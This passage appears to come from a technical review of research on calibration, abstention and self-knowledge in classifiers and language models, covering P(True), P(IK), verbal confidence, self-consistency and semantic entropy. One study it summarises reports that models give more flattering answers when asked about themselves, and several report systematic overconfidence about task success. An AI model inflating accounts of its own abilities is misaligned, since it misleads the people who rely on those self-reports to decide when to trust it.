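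Kamath and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to detect questions from outside SQuAD and made the system abstain on those. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 37.9% of questions, fewer than with softmax, because BERT could have answered many of the unfamiliar questions correctly.

### Unanswerable questions and the model's own mistakes

A system may need to abstain because nobody could answer the question from the passage, or because the model would get it wrong. Suppose a news article reports that a company has moved its office from Leeds to York. Nobody could tell from the article who runs the company. The article does give the office's old location, but a model asked for it might still answer "York".

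SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, adds questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Kamath and colleagues tested whether learning to recognise these questions helps a model abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly. It made almost no difference. With the calibrator, the area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) was 18.4 for a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 18.5 for one trained on the original dataset.

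Confidence scores barely helped identify unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, thresholding the calibrator's output scored 54% and thresholding softmax scored 53%, against 49% for always giving the most common response. The unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs has little basis for telling them apart. Training a model to reject unanswerable questions therefore does not teach it to recognise its own limits.

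### Two replies

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, doubted that such methods were worth using. They compared softmax confidence with dropout, label smoothing and three kinds of calibrator on 17 datasets. None was consistently and considerably better than softmax, and all of them were worse on inputs designed to fool the model.

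For question answering, Varshney and colleagues used the same six datasets as Kamath and colleagues, but they trained their calibrators only on familiar data and reported results for familiar and unfamiliar test sets separately. Kamath and colleagues had also found that calibrators had little advantage over softmax when the test questions all came from one source. The apparent conflict between the two papers is mostly about which test resembles real use, and a deployed system will usually receive a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

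Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, objected to the measure instead. Their system finds Wikipedia passages and extracts an answer from them. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on HotpotQA, where it was right 25% of the time. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 41.0% to 12.5%, but did so by moving every confidence into the range from 10% to 50%, with right and wrong answers mixed together. They proposed a replacement:

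MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence on right answers + average confidence on wrong answers).

A model that gives every answer the same confidence always scores 0.5 on this measure. The system scored 0.457 before temperature scaling and 0.455 after it, so the scaling made almost no difference to its score.

MacroCE has its own flaws. Model B from the first section, which gave 99% confidence to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones, also scores 0.455, although it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Because the measure uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, it rewards exaggeration, like the unsquared weather score.

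### Selective generation

Kamath and colleagues' system could only answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) extended abstention to models that write summaries and translations. Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 shift study, which it cites.

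The natural counterpart of softmax confidence for a whole text is perplexity, which is low when the model gave its own words high probabilities on average. Ren and colleagues tested it on a summariser trained on BBC news articles. For some CNN articles, the summariser's entire output was "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity separated CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, because it was often lower on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

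Their alternative measures how far an input or output lies from the training data inside the network. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and averaging these lists gives one vector, z, for the text. From 10,000 training examples they calculated the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance,

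MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

is the squared distance from the mean, measured relative to that variation. They calculated a second distance in the same way from general web text, and subtracted it:

relative distance = MD(training data) − MD(web text).

Suppose each text is represented by a single number instead of a vector, and that the training data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while web text has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. A text at 1 has a relative distance of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so it looks familiar. A text at 3 has a relative distance of 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, so it looks unfamiliar.

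The table gives the AUROC for telling each foreign source from BBC articles, using the summaries the model wrote.

| Source | Perplexity | Perplexity averaged over 10 dropout passes | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 38 other news publishers | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Chat conversations | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

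The distance also requires hardly any extra computation, unlike running the model several times with dropout. It worked less well for translation. Its AUROC on legal documents was below 0.4, meaning they tended to score as more familiar than the ordinary test sentences. This did no harm, because the translation model did better on legal documents than on text from any other source.

Detecting that a text is unfamiliar does not show whether the output is good, so Ren and colleagues paid people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For perplexity, τ was 0.26 on BBC articles and 0.07 on chat conversations.

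They then ranked the summaries by perplexity and by relative distance, converted the ranks to percentiles and added each summary's two percentiles. This raised τ on the four sources together to 0.42, from 0.30 for perplexity alone. Distance alone reached 0.39 on the mixture but only 0.05 on BBC articles. Much of the value of distance therefore came from separating sources the summariser handled well from those it handled badly, as with Kamath and colleagues' calibrator.

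Ren and colleagues explained the combination of perplexity and distance in terms borrowed from work on classifiers. They treated perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

To test abstention, they withheld a growing share of the summaries, starting with the worst scores, and plotted the average rating of the rest, much like a risk–coverage curve. The combined score gave the highest average rating at almost every abstention rate. The system withheld Reddit and chat summaries first and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN ones until it was withholding about 30% of the total.

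### Calibrated confidence for free-form answers

A system can use a sum of percentiles to decide which summaries to withhold, but the sum is not the probability that a summary is accurate. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had already made such probabilities a research goal in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Dan Hendrycks had introduced the maximum-softmax baseline with Kevin Gimpel, and two of his co-authors on the 2021 paper, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

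The 2016 paper had treated overconfidence as part of the problem of distributional change. The 2021 paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, placed calibration under monitoring because people who supervise a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it. It said a model should therefore convey its "domain of competence", the set of inputs it can handle. It cited Guo and colleagues on overconfidence, and it cited the 2019 benchmark for its claim that calibration is harder on data unlike the training data.

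They made two proposals that went beyond classifiers. Future systems could state their uncertainty in language, for example that event A has a 60% chance if event B occurs and a 25% chance if it does not. Researchers could also teach models to attach calibrated confidence to free-form sentences and paragraphs, the case that Jiang and colleagues had left out.

The next part of the paper, on honesty, argues that language models did not accurately represent their own understanding and that researchers should find ways to make them assert only what they believe.

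## 2022: Language models are asked what they know

Two 2022 papers attached calibrated confidence to free-form answers, as Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed. Earlier researchers had mostly measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to its own output. In these papers, the model instead produced an estimate of the chance that an answer was right.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their long-term aim was to train honest AI systems, and they argued that a system can be honest about its confidence only if it can recognise what it does and does not know.

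### Lettered options and "none of the above"

They began with multiple-choice questions, which the model answered by giving the letter of one of the listed options. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. They averaged calibration error over ten equally filled bins. This error generally fell as models got larger, and it fell further when the prompt contained five worked examples.

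Answering with a letter removes the problem of wording, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both option (B). The models' calibration was worse when they had to copy out the whole option.

Choosing from a list only requires knowing which option is the most plausible. To test whether the models could judge each option on its own merits, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, accuracy dropped sharply and calibration worsened. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not fix this. Rudner and Toner's zip-code reader, by contrast, could not answer "none of the above" because it had no such label.

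### P(True)

Asking about one answer at a time worked better. Researchers gave the model a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model puts on (A). When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

The researchers then had the models judge their own answers. The tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic, Python programming, maths word problems from the GSM8K set, and LAMBADA, where the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. This was harder because models tend to rate their own mistakes as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

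Without worked examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Nearly every arithmetic answer, right or wrong, got a P(True) above 50%. Adding worked examples mainly improved calibration and did little to improve how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones.

The model's evaluations of its own answers improved further when the prompt included several answers it had sampled for the same question. For the question "Who was the third US president?", the prompt might list five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington) and then ask whether "James Monroe" is correct. This helped on all the short-answer tasks and less on programs and word problems. It likely helped because the list contains information that a single answer does not. In this example, the list includes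 a better candidate, Thomas Jefferson, and shows that the model produced it twice.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than the models' answers overall, and this gap widened with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

### P(IK)

P(True) needs an answer to judge. The same team also wanted the probability that a model would answer correctly before it had proposed anything, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They trained it in three steps:

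1. Sample 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1 and grade them.
2. Turn each graded answer into a training example that contains only the question and a label, "I know" for a right answer and "I don't know" for a wrong one. A question with 20 right answers produces 20 copies of the first label and 10 of the second.
3. Add an extra output to the network that reads the question and gives a single probability. Train the whole network on these examples with the log loss.

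Log loss is a proper score, so the best value for the question in step 2 is the model's own success rate, 20/30 or 67%. A success rate is not quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher who commented on a draft, gave the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 75%.

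On trivia questions held back from training, P(IK) was very well calibrated for the largest model. It also changed sensibly when the prompt included extra information, though the model had been trained on questions alone. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Hints for word problems also raised P(IK), and longer hints raised it more. Misleading hints still raised it somewhat, but hints from a different problem lowered it.

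### From trivia to other tasks

The main test was whether P(IK) trained on trivia alone would work on other tasks. The table compares that version with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC: trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks | Brier score: trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
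| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A predictor trained only on trivia could still rank arithmetic problems by whether the model could do them, but its confidences were poorly calibrated. Its AUROC on arithmetic was 0.928, higher than on trivia. The problems ranged from "4 plus 9" to "423 times 740", so their difficulty was probably easy to see. But its Brier score was 0.194, against 0.042 after training on arithmetic. Suppose a model can do half the problems, and a predictor gives 40% to those and 10% to the rest. The ranking is perfect, but the Brier score is 0.185 because 40% is much too low for problems the model can do.

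On LAMBADA the predictor failed on both properties. Its AUROC of 0.606 was only a little better than guessing, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. It gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, including those the model could complete.

The GSM8K scores are harder to interpret. The model solved few of these problems, so a predictor can get a low Brier score by giving every problem a low probability.

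Most of the calibration errors on new tasks were due to underconfidence, whereas image classifiers usually become overconfident when the data change. On GSM8K, however, training on four tasks instead of one changed the error from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence, even though it improved calibration.

The shift also differs from the one Ovadia and colleagues studied, where models produced both classifications and confidence scores for distorted photographs. The Anthropic models had seen trivia, arithmetic and code during pre-training, and their answers did not depend on how P(IK) was trained, so only the predictor of success was applied to unfamiliar data.

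### Confidence in words

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tried training a model to write its P(IK) as a percentage, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made it their main method in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 61%".

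They preferred stated confidence partly because the probability of a text also depends on its wording. Stated confidence also works for systems that produce text but give no access to probabilities.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" introduced CalibratedMath, a test set of 21 kinds of arithmetic question that a program can generate and grade. Each kind has easier and harder versions, depending on the number of digits and the format. GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ from people's, so it could not become well calibrated by copying how people express doubt.

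Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction and tested it on two other groups of tasks. The "multiply-divide" tasks were harder for GPT-3. The "multi-answer" tasks, which had questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", were much easier. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the multi-answer tasks and 21% on the training tasks, so a well-calibrated model had to raise its confidence substantially on questions of a new type.

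The answers stayed fixed, and only the confidence changed. For each training question, the target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of the same type and difficulty. If GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong, its correct answer to 10 × 10 therefore has a low target.

The table compares stated percentages with three alternatives: the probability of the answer's own text, the probability of the word "True" after training on graded answers (much like P(True)), and the single number that best fit the training questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins with equal numbers of answers.

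| Method | Multi-answer: Brier score | Calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 16.4% | 0.155 | 19.0% |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 33.7% | 0.104 | 9.4% |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 38.4% | 0.117 | 7.1% |
| Same number every time | 0.341 | 31.1% | 0.153 | 8.5% |

The stated percentage was by far the best on the multi-answer questions. On multiplication and division it was the worst on both measures, with a Brier score slightly higher than the constant's and a calibration error more than twice as high. Lin and colleagues described the model as moderately calibrated under a substantial shift, which seems fair for the two groups of questions together.

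All the trained methods were underconfident on the multi-answer questions. Training on multiplication and division instead made this worse, with a calibration error of 40.7% for the stated percentage. GPT-3 was so bad at multiplication and division that confidence targets above 50% hardly ever appeared in training, while most multi-answer tasks needed them. The trained model seemed to produce only percentages it had seen during training. A model trained on hard questions is therefore underconfident on easy ones, and a model trained on easy questions would presumably be overconfident on hard ones.

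The training targets also raise the question of whether GPT-3 had learned anything beyond which questions are hard. The researchers compared a simple statistical model, which used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format, with a version of GPT-3 that expressed its confidence in five verbal levels instead of percentages. On the multi-answer questions, the simple model's Brier score was 0.297 and GPT-3's was 0.290 (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the simple model scored 0.177 and GPT-3 scored 0.127. Surface features therefore explain nearly all of GPT-3's Brier score on the multi-answer questions, but not on multiplication and division. GPT-3 also needed only 50 examples in its prompt to approach the calibration of the trained version, which suggests that it already had some internal features related to its chance of being right.

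### The sources of the 2022 papers

Both papers grew directly out of the research on classifiers. Lin and colleagues took their definition of calibration from Guo and colleagues and cited the 2019 benchmark as a precedent for testing calibration under shift. They cited Nixon and colleagues when they introduced their binned measure. They also discussed work by Desai and Durrett, Jiang and colleagues, and Kamath and colleagues, and noted that such methods usually corrected overconfidence on unfamiliar data, whereas their own problem was the opposite. They cited neither Chow nor El-Yaniv and Wiener, so the older theory of abstention reached them only through Kamath and colleagues.

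Kadavath and colleagues cited nearly all the same work, along with Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline and Varshney and colleagues' comparison of abstention methods. The Anthropic team included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dan Hendrycks commented on both their paper and the GPT-3 study, and the team also thanked Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, two of the GPT-3 study's three authors.

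Both papers also cited work from a separate line of research on honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021), co-written by Evans, discussed how to develop and govern AI that does not lie, and an Anthropic paper from the same year described training a general language assistant. The Anthropic team used honesty as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and the absence of deception. Calibration, which had been the goal for Guo and colleagues, became part of this broader goal.

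Lin and colleagues also explained why a calibrated model is not necessarily honest. They called a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally. A model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, and the confidence it expressed would then not reflect its internal state.

The Anthropic team considered a 2020 paper by Sabrina Mielke and colleagues the earlier work most similar to theirs. Mielke's team had adjusted how confidently a chatbot phrased its replies to match its chance of being correct.

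### Self-knowledge or general difficulty?

A predictor could do well on all these tests by learning which questions are hard in general. That would be enough for abstention, since Chow's rule requires only the right probability. But it would not be self-knowledge, and the predictor would fail on questions that are easy for one model and hard for others.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same architecture. The "curated" model trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the "web" model trained on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each then learned P(IK) from its own results on trivia. The two models got many of the same questions right, so the informative questions were those only one answered correctly.

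| | 650 questions only the curated model got right | 826 questions only the web model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Curated model's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Web model's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, the two models should give about the same average to the same questions. Each gave about six points more to the questions it could answer, so P(IK) carries a little information specific to each model.

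In a second experiment, they trained each model on the other's results. The two models predicted the curated model's success equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. The web model predicted its own success better than the curated model did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. They called these results mixed but encouraging.

Later researchers repeated this kind of comparison with larger models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two openly available models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from MMLU questions alone whether each of them would answer correctly. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. The main accuracy figures, 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen, are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly and a predictor that always predicted "correct" would do about as well.

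Their stronger evidence comes from an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on the graded answers of eight different models. It judged Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890. A version with the same amount of training, but only on Llama3.1-8B's graded answers, reached 0.857, so training on other models' answers helped more than training on additional answers from Llama3.1-8B.

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide knowledge specific to one of them. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity as it read a question, to predict whether its answer would be right. Probes trained on a different model's activity generally predicted this about as well. But the models succeeded or failed together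 on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe that predicted one model's success would largely predict another's.

Like the Anthropic test, this comparison used questions where two models differed. Probes on a model's own activity were consistently better for facts but had no advantage for maths. The advantage for facts grew in the deeper layers, where Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether the model has managed to recall the fact. The difficulty of a maths problem seems to depend more on the problem than on the model.

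The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on trivia questions when averaged over the layers. The published figures imply that even a model's own probe scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these contested questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly finds that, in detecting false answers, much less of the model's own awareness remains than earlier results suggested once features of the question are controlled for.

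Training can strengthen the model-specific part. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for choosing correctly between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths or science, then tested the models' decisions on 722 programming problems. For comparison, they measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each problem in 32 attempts.

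Qwen3's decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's. Their correlation with OLMoE's success rate, after controlling for Qwen3's, was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is better evidence of self-assessment than the 2022 test, because the training for these decisions included nothing like the programming problems. But it depends on a single comparison model, and a closer relative of Qwen3 might have predicted the decisions better.

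The study also found a problem with training a whole model to predict itself, as the Anthropic team did for P(IK). When Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model simply to output the right decision, it kept only 13% of its original maths performance, so its assessments described the original model's abilities rather than its own. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, preserved about 100% of the original performance. Yang and colleagues noted that the Anthropic team had not compared problem-solving before and after training.

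Larger models do not seem to know themselves better. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one test, each model predicted its own accuracy on different MMLU subjects after seeing the actual questions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the model's actual accuracy. The correlation was 0.40 when the model was asked instead how "capable AI agents in general" would do, 0.62 for the average of the other models' predictions about themselves, and 0.83 for the other models' average measured accuracy.

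Blandfort and Pawar point out that this test leaves little room for self-knowledge, because only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a model. But the pattern was similar across nine kinds of behaviour, some of which differed widely between models. For most of the nine, first-person questions mainly made the answers more flattering.

A model may predict its own behaviour well without examining itself. In an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it. In the tests that paper covers, a simple probe given only the numerical encoding of the input did as well as the models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models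 predict themselves better than they predict others, but argues that this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing.

The difficulty that models pick up also differs from difficulty for people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' ratings of how hard exam questions were predicted the models' own mistakes with an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than chance.

### Forecasting success before starting a task

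P(IK) is more useful when an attempt uses a lot of resources. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying. Every model was overconfident. Most ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for a trend of improvement among the Claude models.

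The researchers then offered the models nine contracts in turn. Solving a task earned a dollar, failing cost a dollar and declining cost nothing, so by Chow's reasoning a model should accept only if its chance of success is above 50%. The researchers picked tasks that each model could solve half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after failures and was accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose even though its ranking of the tasks did not improve.

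Models' estimates did not reliably improve as they worked through longer tasks. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after each step of a software repair, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

Models were also overconfident in tests from late 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks. The estimates were 13 percentage points too high for the best-calibrated model and 38 points too high for the worst. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the gap grew by 2 to 3 points. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had models read the log of their own completed engineering work and forecast the work's score on hidden tests. Their forecasts were 13 to 40 points too high on average.

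These results resemble the classifiers' overconfidence, which grows as accuracy falls, rather than the underconfidence of 2022. Differences in method may explain this. P(IK) and the GPT-3 percentages were trained on graded answers, while the newer models were just asked for an estimate. The newer models had also been post-trained, which even in 2022 left the Anthropic models poorly calibrated until the researchers raised the temperature.

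The separation between ranking and calibration has lasted. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each with at least an even chance of being settled by the model, and estimate that chance for each one. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were faulty as stated, and the model worked on the remaining 87 for about three weeks.

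On average, the model estimated a 61.7% chance of solving each of the 87 conjectures, which implies about 54 solutions. It produced 9, all formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. But its estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

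The researchers' choice of problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence. They kept only conjectures with an estimate of 50% or more, which favours those whose estimate happened to be too high and leaves out any that the model rated as unlikely but could have solved. Still, the gap between 61.7% and 10.3% is too large for selection to obviously explain all of it. The AUROC is also imprecise because there were only nine successes.

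## 2021–2026: From disagreement between networks to disagreement between samples

P(IK) and GPT-3's stated percentages, which researchers had trained on graded answers, became less reliable on new kinds of question. Deep ensembles, which had done best overall in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, need no such training, but training several language models is expensive. Researchers therefore turned to a cheaper substitute, which was to compare several answers from the same model.

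### Ensembles of translation models

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Malinin and Gales applied deep ensembles to models that write text one token at a time. They trained ten networks to translate English into German, ten to translate it into French, and six to transcribe speech. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their random starting weights. They chose this kind of ensemble partly because of the 2019 benchmark.

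Malinin and Gales split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the disagreement between them, as earlier researchers had done for classifiers. Calculating these quantities for a classifier means summing over a fixed list of labels, but for a translation the sum would cover every possible sentence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so they estimated the quantities from the few most probable translations.

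Total uncertainty was better than disagreement at finding the ensemble's own bad translations. For English to German, it scored 46 against 29 for disagreement, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect. Disagreement was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of input from ordinary English news sentences, using the English-to-German ensemble.

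| Input | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| English with the words in random order | 0.827 | 0.965 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.796 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.892 |

When the networks received French or German, they copied the text into the output with high confidence. Their total uncertainty was therefore lower than for ordinary English, which is why the first column falls well below 0.5. The ten networks still disagreed more than they did on English. With only one network, a researcher could have measured its confidence but not this disagreement.

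### Voting among samples

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wrote that an ensemble would probably improve their results, but that training several large models is often too expensive. Developers also rarely release more than one version of a leading model trained in the same way. But unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can produce a different text each time it is sampled, which provides another source of variation.

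Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation to improve accuracy. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples that reason step by step.
2. Sample many solutions to the new problem, usually 40, instead of taking the single greedy one.
3. Ignore the reasoning and choose the most common final answer.

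One problem was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different steps. Voting works when correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer and mistakes lead to different ones.

On the GSM8K word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. The Google team called the method a "self-ensemble" and compared it with other ways of getting varied answers. LaMDA, a smaller Google model, solved 17.1% of the problems with one greedy answer. Voting raised this to 18.6% across three sets of examples, 19.2% across 40 reorderings of the examples, and 27.7% across 40 samples. Ensembles of different models also did much worse than self-consistency.

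Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They suggested using this share to estimate uncertainty, so that a model could "know when it doesn't know". The model's own probabilities were less useful. They were similar across its solutions, and weighting the votes by them left PaLM's accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.1%.

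The vote requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Wang and colleagues noted that it could extend to free text, given a good way to tell whether two answers agree.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues measured uncertainty by comparing a model's samples. Yarin Gal, one of the co-authors, had introduced Monte Carlo dropout with Zoubin Ghahramani, and the paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2019 benchmark and deep ensembles. They argue that those methods are of limited help with free text, where many different sentences can mean the same thing.

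Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France.

The model answers the question ten times, and no two answers have the same wording. Seven of them mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin.

A second, smaller model groups the answers by deciding whether one implies another, given the question. Desai and Durrett had used this inference task to test calibration. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group, but "It's Paris" and "It's Paris, which has two million inhabitants" do not, because the first does not imply the second.

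**Compute.** Let P(c) be the share of the answers in group c. Then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Rome | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Berlin | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The result is 0.80 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Without the grouping, each of the ten wordings would have a share of 0.1, and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten answers had meant Paris, the entropy by wording would still have been 2.30 nats, but the semantic entropy would have been zero.

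The original version adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the answers in each group. Counting answers, as in the example, is a later variant for models whose probabilities are unavailable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that counting worked about as well.

The result depends on the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues checked their groups against 300 hand-labelled answers, and the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a grouping that was too strict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups, so it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

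### How well semantic entropy ranks answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of openly available base models, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA has trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, and CoQA has questions about a passage. The results are for the largest model they tested, which has 30 billion parameters.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
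| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of meanings in ten samples, when right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings in ten samples, when wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than entropy over wordings (with or without a correction for length), overlap in wording between the samples, and P(True). Its lead over P(True) was especially large, but the comparison was a little unfair. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller model than the Anthropic team and had room for only ten worked examples instead of 20.

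Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied but less accurate, and a temperature of 0.5 worked best. The Anthropic team had used 1.0 when it tested entropy as a baseline, which probably made entropy look weaker than it was.

Kuhn and colleagues reported only AUROC because a language model assigns probabilities to texts, not meanings. To calculate a Brier score, they would have needed the total probability of all the ways to write the correct answer. They therefore kept the ranking of answers from earlier research but did not measure calibration.

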